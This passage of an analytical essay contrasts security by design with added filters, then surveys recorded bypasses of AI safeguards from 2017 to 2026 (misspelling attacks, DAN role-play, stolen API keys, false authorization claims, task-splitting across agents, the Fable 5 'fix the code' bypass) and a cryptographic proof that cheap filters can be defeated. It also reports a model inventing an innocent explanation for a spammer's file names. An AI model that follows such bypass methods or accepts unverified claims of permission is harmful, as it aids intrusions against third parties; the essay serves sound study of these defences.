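Google's simulation uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, e^(−2), or about 14%, of the original vulnerabilities remain, so new code has about 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. The average lifetimes in a separate study of open-source software give a ratio of 3.4. A team that changes only how it writes new code is therefore addressing the code with the most vulnerabilities per line first. Google was also improving the safety of its older code during these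 years, which may account for some of the decline.

The latest published share of memory-safety flaws among Android's vulnerabilities is lower still, falling below 20% for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). That share may have changed since then. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

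Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code. An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but if such flaws turn up at random, that count is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, still around 900 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison probably favours Rust somewhat, because people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code.

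The one known flaw also shows why Google has kept its added protections. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check, such as communicating with hardware. A mistake in unsafe code let an image-handling component write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator, which gives programs memory, puts forbidden zones around large blocks, so the mistake caused a crash instead of silent damage and an attacker could not have exploited it. Google fixed the flaw before public release. This added protection caught a failure of the built-in one because it did not depend on Rust's compiler.

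Google's programmers had little reason to resist the switch to Rust. Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than C++ code, and the team had to roll back medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often. This protection made the work faster, whereas the guards that German machine operators disabled had slowed them down.

### DVD copy protection

The Content Scramble System (CSS), the copy protection that film studios built into DVDs, failed badly. The film on each disc was encrypted, and every licensed player contained a key that unlocked a second key on the disc, which in turn gave access to the film. The studios wanted to stop customers from copying films, but each customer owned a player that held everything needed to decrypt them.

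In 1999 hackers extracted a poorly hidden key from a software DVD player. That October a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet, and anyone who downloaded it could decrypt a DVD without understanding how the encryption worked. Prosecutors in Norway charged Jon Lech Johansen, a teenager who had helped write DeCSS, but the courts acquitted him.

The designers of CSS had planned for a leak by making it possible to leave a compromised player's key off future discs, so that the player couldn't play them. This couldn't protect discs that people already owned, and cryptographers soon found that they didn't need a leaked key. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, and flaws in the cipher shortened the search enough for a home computer to finish it in under a minute.

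A stronger cipher would have prevented that shortcut, but not the original theft, because a player has to decrypt the film to show it. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in 1975 that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, and that nobody could realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. They wanted designers to rely on keys that are easy to protect. The studios could not protect theirs, because they had to put a copy in every player. Building CSS into the DVD format did not help. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position, because it has given every user a complete copy of the model it wants to control.

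### Spam filters

Spam filtering, by contrast, is an added protection that is worth having even though spammers evade it every day. They have misspelled words, put text into pictures and padded messages with innocent phrases. When filter makers respond, spammers adjust, and some spam always gets through.

Email remains usable because a junk message that gets past the filter takes the recipient only a few seconds to deal with. If someone is sent 50 junk messages a day and the filter stops 99% of them, one gets through every two days on average. Few people would turn the filter off because of that one message.

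Filters also reduce what spammers earn. In 2008, researchers in California infiltrated a spam network and tracked nearly 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy. These led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages. When the return is that low, even an imperfect filter can make spamming less attractive.

The same filter is much less adequate against a forged invoice written for one company's accounts department, where a single missed message can cost millions. The tolerable failure rate for an AI filter also depends on the harm a failure could do. An occasional insult from a chatbot is comparable to a missed spam message, but if one complete answer could help someone kill many people, a 99% success rate is not reassuring.

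Filters can also block harmless content. Losing a job offer to a spam filter is usually worse than reading an advertisement, so email services put suspicious messages in a folder where the user can still find them. Mistakes by a chatbot's filter are harder to correct, because showing the user a blocked answer would defeat the filter's purpose.

### The conditions for protection by design

Designing a flaw out requires a rule precise enough for a machine to apply without judgement, such as "treat whatever is in this placeholder as a surname". "Block junk mail" is not precise enough, since whether a message is junk depends partly on who receives it. Many harmful requests to chatbots present the same difficulty. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in identical words, so no rule about the words can separate them. Developers who cannot state a precise rule have to use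 a filter that learns from examples or withhold the information from everyone.

The program that enforces the rule must also be small enough for people to verify. Rust shows how difficult verification is, even for specialists. Much of its standard library, the ready-made code that programmers build on, uses unsafe code internally behind a safe interface. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several memory-safety flaws that Microsoft researchers found there using an AI system. Code written entirely in safe Rust could trigger some of them. In each of the three patterns Bae identifies, the unsafe code relied on something it should have checked, such as the correctness of a component the user had supplied.

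The compiler had flaws too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests several ways of using AI to find code that breaks its own implicit rules. According to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), the researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, and it instead produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program in safe Rust that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler flaw that allowed this was more than seven years old.

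The same work found more than 100 flaws in the verifier for eBPF, a part of Linux that lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system. The verifier checks each program before it runs and rejects any it cannot show to be safe. Its purpose is close to that of a reference monitor, but it has grown to many thousands of lines as Linux developers allowed more kinds of program, and no longer meets Anderson's condition that the checker be small.

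The eBPF flaws are probably more serious than the one in Rust's compiler. Ordinary programmers are unlikely to write the strange code that exposes the compiler flaw, so it does little to weaken the Android results. With eBPF, the attacker may write the program and can design it to exploit a flaw. Because nobody fully trusts the eBPF checker, many versions of Linux now apply least privilege and stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs at all.

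A correct check protects a system only if attackers can't go around it. Processors are supposed to stop one program from reading another's memory, and nearly all other software security depends on this. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two ways around this protection, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and works ahead, then discards the results if the guess was wrong. Many Intel processors also worked ahead while still checking whether the program had permission to read something. By the time they blocked the read, they had already used the forbidden data in further steps.

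The processor discarded the results, as its designers intended, but the work left traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program could work out what the forbidden data had been by timing its own later reads. Meltdown used this to expose the operating system's memory. Spectre, which affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, manipulated the processor's guesses to make another program leak its own secrets. The designers' rules about which data a program could read did not cover what it could learn from timing.

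Operating system makers responded to Meltdown by removing almost all of the system's memory from the address map that ordinary programs run with, so that the processor had nothing secret to reach when it worked ahead. This structural constraint noticeably slowed some tasks. Spectre had no single remedy, and researchers kept finding variants for years. There is little public evidence that criminals have used either flaw widely, perhaps because easier attacks were available. But the repair was slow and expensive because the fault was in the hardware of most computers in use, whereas a company that finds a gap in a filter can often update the filter within days.

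## Bypasses recorded in AI products, 2017 to 2026

People have bypassed AI filters for about as long as companies have offered them to the public. The evidence comes from researchers who bypassed a product's safeguards and published the result, from companies that caught someone misusing their models, and lately from logs that attackers exposed by mistake. It is good evidence that bypasses happen and that some do damage, but poor evidence of how often they happen, because hardly anyone records failed attempts.

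### Early filters and the first ChatGPT jailbreaks

In early 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a program that scores comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The New York Times planned to use it to flag abusive comments for its moderators. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting sentences from Perspective's demonstration page and slightly altered the offensive words, using misspellings and stray punctuation that any reader could still understand. The average score fell from 85% to 14%. The researchers needed only the public web page, and an alteration that worked in one sentence was likely to work in others, so an attacker could keep a list of altered words and reuse them.

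Nine chosen examples can't establish a failure rate. Perspective was somewhat more robust to random misspellings, but it also scored harmless sentences too high. When the researchers negated the insults, for example by denying that someone was stupid, the average score fell only to 76%, because the program responded more to the words than to their meaning. Google later updated it, but *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested a newer version on new sentences and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories.

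Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter on its output. The filter converted each picture into a list of numbers, compared it with the lists for 17 forbidden concepts, and blacked out the picture if any match was close enough. The developers published the numbers but not the concepts. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly by converting likely words into numbers in the same way until they matched. All the concepts concerned sex and nudity. Violent pictures got through because the developers had not set the filter to detect them, which is a gap in coverage and not really a bypass.

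Sexual pictures could also get through the filter if the user asked for enough unrelated detail. One such request evaded it about half the time, because the filter assessed the picture as a whole and the other details weakened the match. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or an unnamed man.

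People who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers didn't need these tricks, because the code was open and they could switch the filter off, much as the German machine operators could unscrew a guard. Rando and colleagues thought that keeping sexual images out of the training data would probably work much better than any filter on the output.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with refusal training, and users were posting jailbreaks within days. Many relied on role-play, in which a user asked for a story where a character gives the forbidden answer, or told the model to act as an AI without rules. The best-known persona, DAN (short for "do anything now"), appeared on Reddit that December. OpenAI trained its models to resist the versions in circulation, and users wrote new ones.

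Most of the people who bypassed ChatGPT's early refusals were amateurs who worked by trial and error and shared what they found. The refusals were therefore unreliable even in the strictest sense, that ordinary users could get past them. The consequences were mostly embarrassing for OpenAI, since a model of that generation could do little for a criminal that a search engine could not.

### Criminals and spies

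By 2025 the models were more useful, and criminals had begun to sell access to them. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 at the end of 2024, and in February 2025 named four of the alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected login keys that paying customers had left exposed online, used them to get into hosted AI services, and altered what the services would do. It then resold the access with instructions for making harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities.

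The stolen keys weakened account enforcement, because a ban would have hit a customer whose only mistake was leaving a key exposed. The buyers also didn't have to find or understand a bypass. Microsoft cancelled the keys it knew about, strengthened its safeguards and got a court order to seize a website the group depended on.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test, and they split the intrusion into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The AI also sometimes hindered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and inventing login details that did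 not work.

Account review eventually stopped the activity after refusal training had failed to. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September, banned the accounts over the next ten days or so and warned the victims, some of whom had already lost data. Outside researchers complained that the report included no technical details they could use to check it.

Both cases involved organised groups. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published evidence about a wider range of people. Programming tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor keep records of the user's requests on the user's own machine. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that some attackers had accidentally exposed these records online, and Talos collected them.

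Talos found that most of the attackers claimed to have permission. They told the model that they owned the equipment, or that they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a project across several sessions. One, apparently Russian-speaking, stored a claim of blanket authorization in the model's long-term memory to avoid repeating it. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

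In one example, an operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of people. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his website. The model could not check this, but it dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere.

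A more careful reading of the conversation would not have shown whether the user was an owner or an attacker because, as with the nurse and the poisoner, that information is outside the text. Talos also found someone who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, working under a real bug bounty agreement, who used a model to document more than 40 flaws. The model was right to help. A company that wants to help this researcher and refuse the attacker has to verify who is asking, for instance by reserving its most capable hacking tools for organisations it has vetted.

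One framework, Hephaestus, divided intrusions among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow jobs and neutral instructions, so that no single agent received a request that looked like an attack. Its operators therefore did not need to persuade a model to help. Talos found that they had broken into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign of resistance from the models.

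Talos concludes that guardrails "accomplished little" even when they engaged, but its cases are somewhat more mixed. One man with little knowledge of programming asked for software to flood websites with traffic, saying he was testing his home network, and the model built it. When his later messages suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, the model began to object, and its continued objections made every repair to the software difficult. The refusals came too late to keep him from getting the basic tool, but they may have limited what he could do with it.

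Models also frequently asked less experienced bug hunters for proof of authorization. Repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was sometimes enough to get help, but at other times the models still required proof.

A Spanish-speaking attacker had more trouble. He spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help him find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and failed. He then switched to an "uncensored" model, one without refusals, and it did the work. In at least one case his agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The first model's safeguards worked as designed but did not protect the victims. How much a refusal protects anyone therefore depends partly on how much worse the next available model is. The substitute was good enough for this attacker, but it might not be for someone attempting something harder.

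### The attempts nobody records

Talos's cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Talos doesn't report how many logs it examined or how many requests models granted or refused. Even with those numbers, the sample would overrepresent people who succeeded, since those who gave up have no malicious project on their machines and are much less likely to attract a researcher's attention. Suppose that 20 people in such a collection got a model to build something harmful. The safeguards would be close to useless if 25 people had tried, but they would have stopped 99% of would-be attackers if 2,000 had tried and most had given up after a refusal or two.

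The same records also miss successful bypasses, because careful attackers don't leave their logs on the open internet and Anthropic can only report campaigns it detects. The recorded number of successful bypasses is therefore certainly too low, even though the recorded success rate is probably too high.

Companies could supply some of the missing figures, and Anthropic has published one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that when the model appeared in June 2026, its filters were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Figures on blocks in ordinary use are rare, but this one combines attacks with harmless requests that fall within Anthropic's safety margin. Calculating how often attacks succeed would also require the number that the filters missed, which the company cannot observe directly.

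Incident records are more useful for learning how people bypass safeguards. Judging by Talos's logs, a plausible lie is often enough, though a laboratory test with elaborate encodings could lead a developer to think its main problem is strange-looking text. The records also show which protections took effect after the first one failed.

### Fable 5 goes offline

The best-documented bypass of 2026 took two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for eighteen days, though it may not have helped any criminals. Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share an underlying model that Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic made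 Fable 5 available to everyone and relied on its safeguards to keep the public from using the underlying model's hacking abilities.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, AISI and private firms had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also started keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it lost goodwill with customers by doing so. It had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

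Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do something its filters were supposed to block. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their report, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberate vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

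On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. An official told Axios that the department had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

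The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet applied to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether someone who sends questions to a model over the internet has received an export, since the model stays where it is.

On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

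### Three accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was the main public source for the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) covers his June 13 statement. Two days later, dozens of security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes the letter. The three sides disagreed about both what the Amazon researchers had found and what to do.

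| | US government (Sacks) | Anthropic | Outside security experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the bypass gave access to** | The restricted hacking abilities of Mythos | Routine defensive work that the filters blocked only as a precaution | Ordinary bug fixing. Moussouris does not consider it a bypass at all |
| **How serious it was** | Serious, because it let people operate a cyberweapon | Minor, because weaker models could do the same things | Not unique to Fable. Other commercial and open-weight models could reproduce the results |
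| **What should have happened** | Anthropic should have fixed it or withdrawn the model | A narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used product | The government should lift the controls, since defenders need this ability |

Anthropic tested whether the researchers could have got the same results without Fable 5. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it asked to write the exploit demonstration succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from the previous year) and Kimi K2.7 (a Chinese model). This is strong evidence that the material in the report was harmless. Neither Sacks nor the officials quoted in the press gave a technical reason to think otherwise.

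It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The known vulnerabilities were minor and fairly simple, so a weak model could find them as well as a strong one. Testing whether the same approach would have released Mythos-level abilities would have required trying it on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

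The experts' verdict was also not fully independent. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had given it to her, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the other signatories had not read the report and relied on descriptions of it and their experience of similar models.

The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. A senior official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the request seriously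 enough. These accounts can be reconciled, because a company that considered a finding trivial and had not seen the details might well have declined to withdraw its main product immediately.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks rather than on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and other agencies had not needed to review the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a gap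 that a government will not accept.

The bypass may not have been the only motive for the export limits. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. In April, however, unauthorised outsiders had got into the restricted Mythos model, helped by information from a data breach. Vetting users avoids having to judge their prompts, but it works only if unvetted people are kept out.

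The government probably never formally demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak. Axios, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, mentioned such a model as one way to end the dispute but added that it might be impossible. Sacks asked for much less, saying that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the reported jailbreak. The difference matters for any rule about AI safeguards because Anthropic could meet the narrower demand within weeks, but it suspects that no developer can currently meet the broader one.

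### The repair and its cost

Anthropic fixed the reported bypass by training a new filter to recognise it. The company says the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases lack the detail an attacker would need.

The 99% figure comes from a static test of one known technique, so it does not measure how long someone would need to find a different wording that works. Still, the repair took about two weeks and did not require Anthropic to retrain the main model, which is an advantage of placing the protection outside the model.

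Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On launch day, security workers had already joked about how little Fable 5 would do for them. Moussouris was right that defenders would be worse served, though wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same work as finding one to exploit it, so a filter that stops attackers will also hinder defenders.

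The false alarms probably outweighed the new filter's benefit, at least if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, because the filter withheld from Fable 5's users something they could get from Haiku 4.5. But it also got the model back online, which mattered a great deal to Anthropic and its customers. The company promised to reduce the false alarms, and it announced further changes to the safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

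### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute might have been shorter if the two sides had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates jailbreaks by capability gain (how far they take a user beyond existing tools), breadth (the number of different offensive tasks they work for), ease of weaponization and discoverability. Anthropic also promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class. It invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug bounty company HackerOne.

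The Amazon bypass would have scored very unevenly. Its capability gain was close to zero if weaker models could do the same. Its breadth is hard to judge, because a request to fix code works on almost any code but led to an exploit only once in the report. Making the request took no skill, although the later steps did.

Anthropic's draft has no rule for combining the four scores, and different rules could give very different results. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the Amazon bypass gets 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 3 for discoverability. Adding the scores gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplication seems to fit the scale's purpose better, since a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is not dangerous however many people know about it. But it makes the result depend heavily on the capability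 score, which the government and Anthropic disagreed about. In June the only published comparison with other models came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

The scores can also become outdated. The capability gain from an old jailbreak shrinks as other developers release better models. Discoverability can rise much faster. On June 12, the Amazon technique was known to its authors, Anthropic, some officials and perhaps a few others. By June 16, Moussouris had described it on her company's website and The Atlantic had printed the wording, so a discoverability score assigned on June 12 would have been out of date.

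## Mathematical limits on filters

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a jailbreak-proof model. Recorded bypasses don't show whether this weakness is temporary, because a better filter might have stopped them all. Several research groups have instead looked for proofs that some attacks would defeat any filter of a given kind, however well its developer trained it. How far these proofs apply to real products depends on their assumptions about the attacker, the filter and the model.

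The most important limit comes from cryptography. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects cannot work for every model. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, is one of the paper's six authors.

### Cheap filters and indistinguishable prompts

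Ball and colleagues consider a model that gives harmful answers to some prompts and a filter that reads each prompt first and passes or blocks it. The filter's developers can query the model while they train the filter, but they have no access to its weights. A program, G, represents ordinary users by writing harmless prompts. The filter must pass nearly all of these, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a success. G must also be able to write a great many different prompts, so the theorem does not cover a service that accepts only a short list of approved questions.

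Suppose the model takes t steps of computing to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A filter counts as efficient here if it takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is ½, for example, the filter must take well under a million steps. Companies build filters much smaller than their main models because a large filter would make the product slow and expensive. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots have.

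Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable if no program within a given time limit can tell, much better than by guessing, which source a text came from. A program with more time might separate them easily. If G′ is the attacker's source of prompts and F is the filter, indistinguishability means that

|Pr(F blocks a prompt from G′) − Pr(F blocks a prompt from G)| ≤ δ,

where δ is very small. A filter that blocks 1% of ordinary prompts can then block at most 1% + δ of the attacker's. To stop half of the attacker's prompts, it would have to turn away nearly half of the ordinary ones.

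### A puzzle that takes time to open

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future. Anyone can open the puzzle by doing a set amount of computing, but nobody can open it much sooner. To make one, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The key to the message is

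r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the result of squaring r t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working side by side are no faster than one.

The sender knows p and q, so they can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 3, q = 11, r = 5 and t = 10, squaring 5 ten times and taking the remainder after division by 33 each time gives 31. The sender can instead divide 2^10, or 1,024, by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20 to get a remainder of 4, then calculate 5^4 = 625, which also leaves 31 when divided by 33. Anyone could find p and q from 33, but nobody has a practical way to do this when the primes are large enough.

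Cryptographers assume that squaring has no other shortcut because no one has found one in decades of work, but no one has proved it. A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Other time-lock puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues have not yet extended their proof to them.

### The input-filter theorem

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and packages the encrypted request with the puzzle. Further processing makes the package look like random zeros and ones to anyone who can't solve the puzzle.

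At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and uses a random number to choose one. The attacker runs G with the package in place of its random numbers, and G writes its usual kind of prompt, which now also encodes the package. The model that receives the prompt, M′, works backwards from it to recover the package, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If M′ finds no harmful request inside a prompt, it answers the prompt normally.

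Working backwards from the text to G's random bits is difficult because a single token may not determine them. If a token has a one in four chance of appearing, G uses two random bits to decide whether it appears, and three of the four combinations leave it out. Its absence therefore doesn't reveal which of those three came up. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the undecided part over into the choice of the next token, until the text determines every bit.

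A fast filter can't detect these prompts. If it could, anyone could use it to tell a package from truly random bits, by having G turn the bits into a prompt and checking the filter's output. That would take far less time than opening the puzzle, and the assumption about squaring rules it out.

Suppose that the model can run a trillion steps and the filter can run 100,000. With the shortcut, the attacker needs only a few thousand multiplications to create a puzzle that takes 500 billion squarings to solve. The filter can do at most one five-millionth of those squarings before it has to decide, and the partial result is useless. The model can solve the puzzle in half its steps. Training the filter on more examples would not help, because it would still run out of time. Giving it more steps would help, because the attacker can only use puzzles that the model has time to solve.

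Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter with more computing power than the model can be defeated if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a request. These versions of the result need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model has to cooperate more closely with the attacker. A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts as well as block them. A hidden watermark that survives the rewriting can still signal a cooperating model to misbehave.

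### The output-filter theorem

A filter on the model's answers would catch plain instructions for a weapon even if the request was disguised. To defeat the filter, an attacker must make the answer hard to judge too. Ball and colleagues accept this, writing that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful.

The paper's output theorem is about answers whose harm appears only later. It assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take much more computation than either can do. The model hides a puzzle in a harmless-looking answer, again by controlling the random numbers it uses to generate text. Creating a puzzle can be much faster than solving it, so the model can create one it could never solve itself. Even a filter with more computing power than the model can't distinguish the answer from a harmless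 one. The harm occurs when something with more time solves the puzzle.

That could be a user who is willing to spend longer on the answer than the filter did. The company could also solve the puzzle eventually if it kept the conversation and used as much computing as the user, but by then the user would already have the answer.

Ball and colleagues also consider harm that depends on how events unfold, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Here the theorem is closer to an analogy, because it constructs a measure of harm around a puzzle, and nobody has shown that the consequences of real business plans are hard to predict in the same way. They may be hard to predict for other reasons, but then the filter's difficulty does not come from cryptography.

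### Contrived models and real ones

M′ checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and in the formal proof it also contains a list of the harmful requests it should obey. The attacker needs no secret arrangement with M′, but somebody must have built it to behave this way. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, points out that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks, because M′ is a new program wrapped around the original model.

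Ball and colleagues reply that an outsider who imposes a filter, such as a regulator, may know nothing about the model's internals. The filter would then have to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. They are right about this. If a company buys a model that someone may have tampered with, no filter that uses little compute can guarantee that the model is safe. But the theorem doesn't show how often a filter fails when the developer trained the model honestly.

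An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), also argues that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

Real models can already decode a message when a user asks them to. But the request is then in the prompt, so a filter with little computing power could block it without decoding the message, though it would also block users with innocent reasons for asking. The prompts in the theorem contain no such request. Ball and colleagues tried simple encodings on real filters and found that the share of known jailbreaks getting past Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The conversations they gave the filter also included the decoded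 text, so a lack of computing power can't explain the failures, and the result supports the theorem less than it seems to.

The 2026 paper's conclusion that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability" also goes beyond the proof. If the model has a budget of a trillion steps and ε is ½, the theorem covers only filters that use far fewer than a million steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's budget would have 100 billion steps. If squaring has no shortcut at all, such a filter probably couldn't open the longest puzzles either, but the theorem does not prove this.

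Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further and suggests that any protection developers build can be bypassed. Marinov and Fitzgerald explicitly note that the main theorem leaves open whether a filter as powerful as the model could work, though they add that such a filter might have its own weaknesses.

### Intelligence and judgment

The title of the paper's 2025 version states its philosophical conclusion. Ball and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot be safe if its intelligence, meaning the powerful model, is separate from its judgment, meaning the filters that allow or block content. The 2026 version has a plainer title and moves the argument to an appendix.

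Their main example is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check the work of more dangerous systems. Ball and colleagues argue that if the checker is weaker than the system it checks, some harmful prompts will get past it. If it is just as capable, they see no reason to use the dangerous system at all.

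The second half of the dilemma is an argument about cost and usefulness, and no theorem supports it. Bengio's checker is deliberately unsuited to acting in the world, so a company might want both systems even if they were equally intelligent. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that a filter as powerful as the model is just as hard to align. This is a serious problem, but a filter that can only pass or block a message has fewer ways to do damage than an agent with access to someone's email and bank account.

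A filter that reads the model's activations falls between a filter outside the model and judgment that is part of it. M′ has to decrypt a hidden request before answering it, so the request must be present somewhere in its internal calculations. The filter might detect it there without solving the puzzle again. Ball and colleagues allow for this, since their conclusion concerns filters without access to the model's internals, and they want government auditors to have such access.

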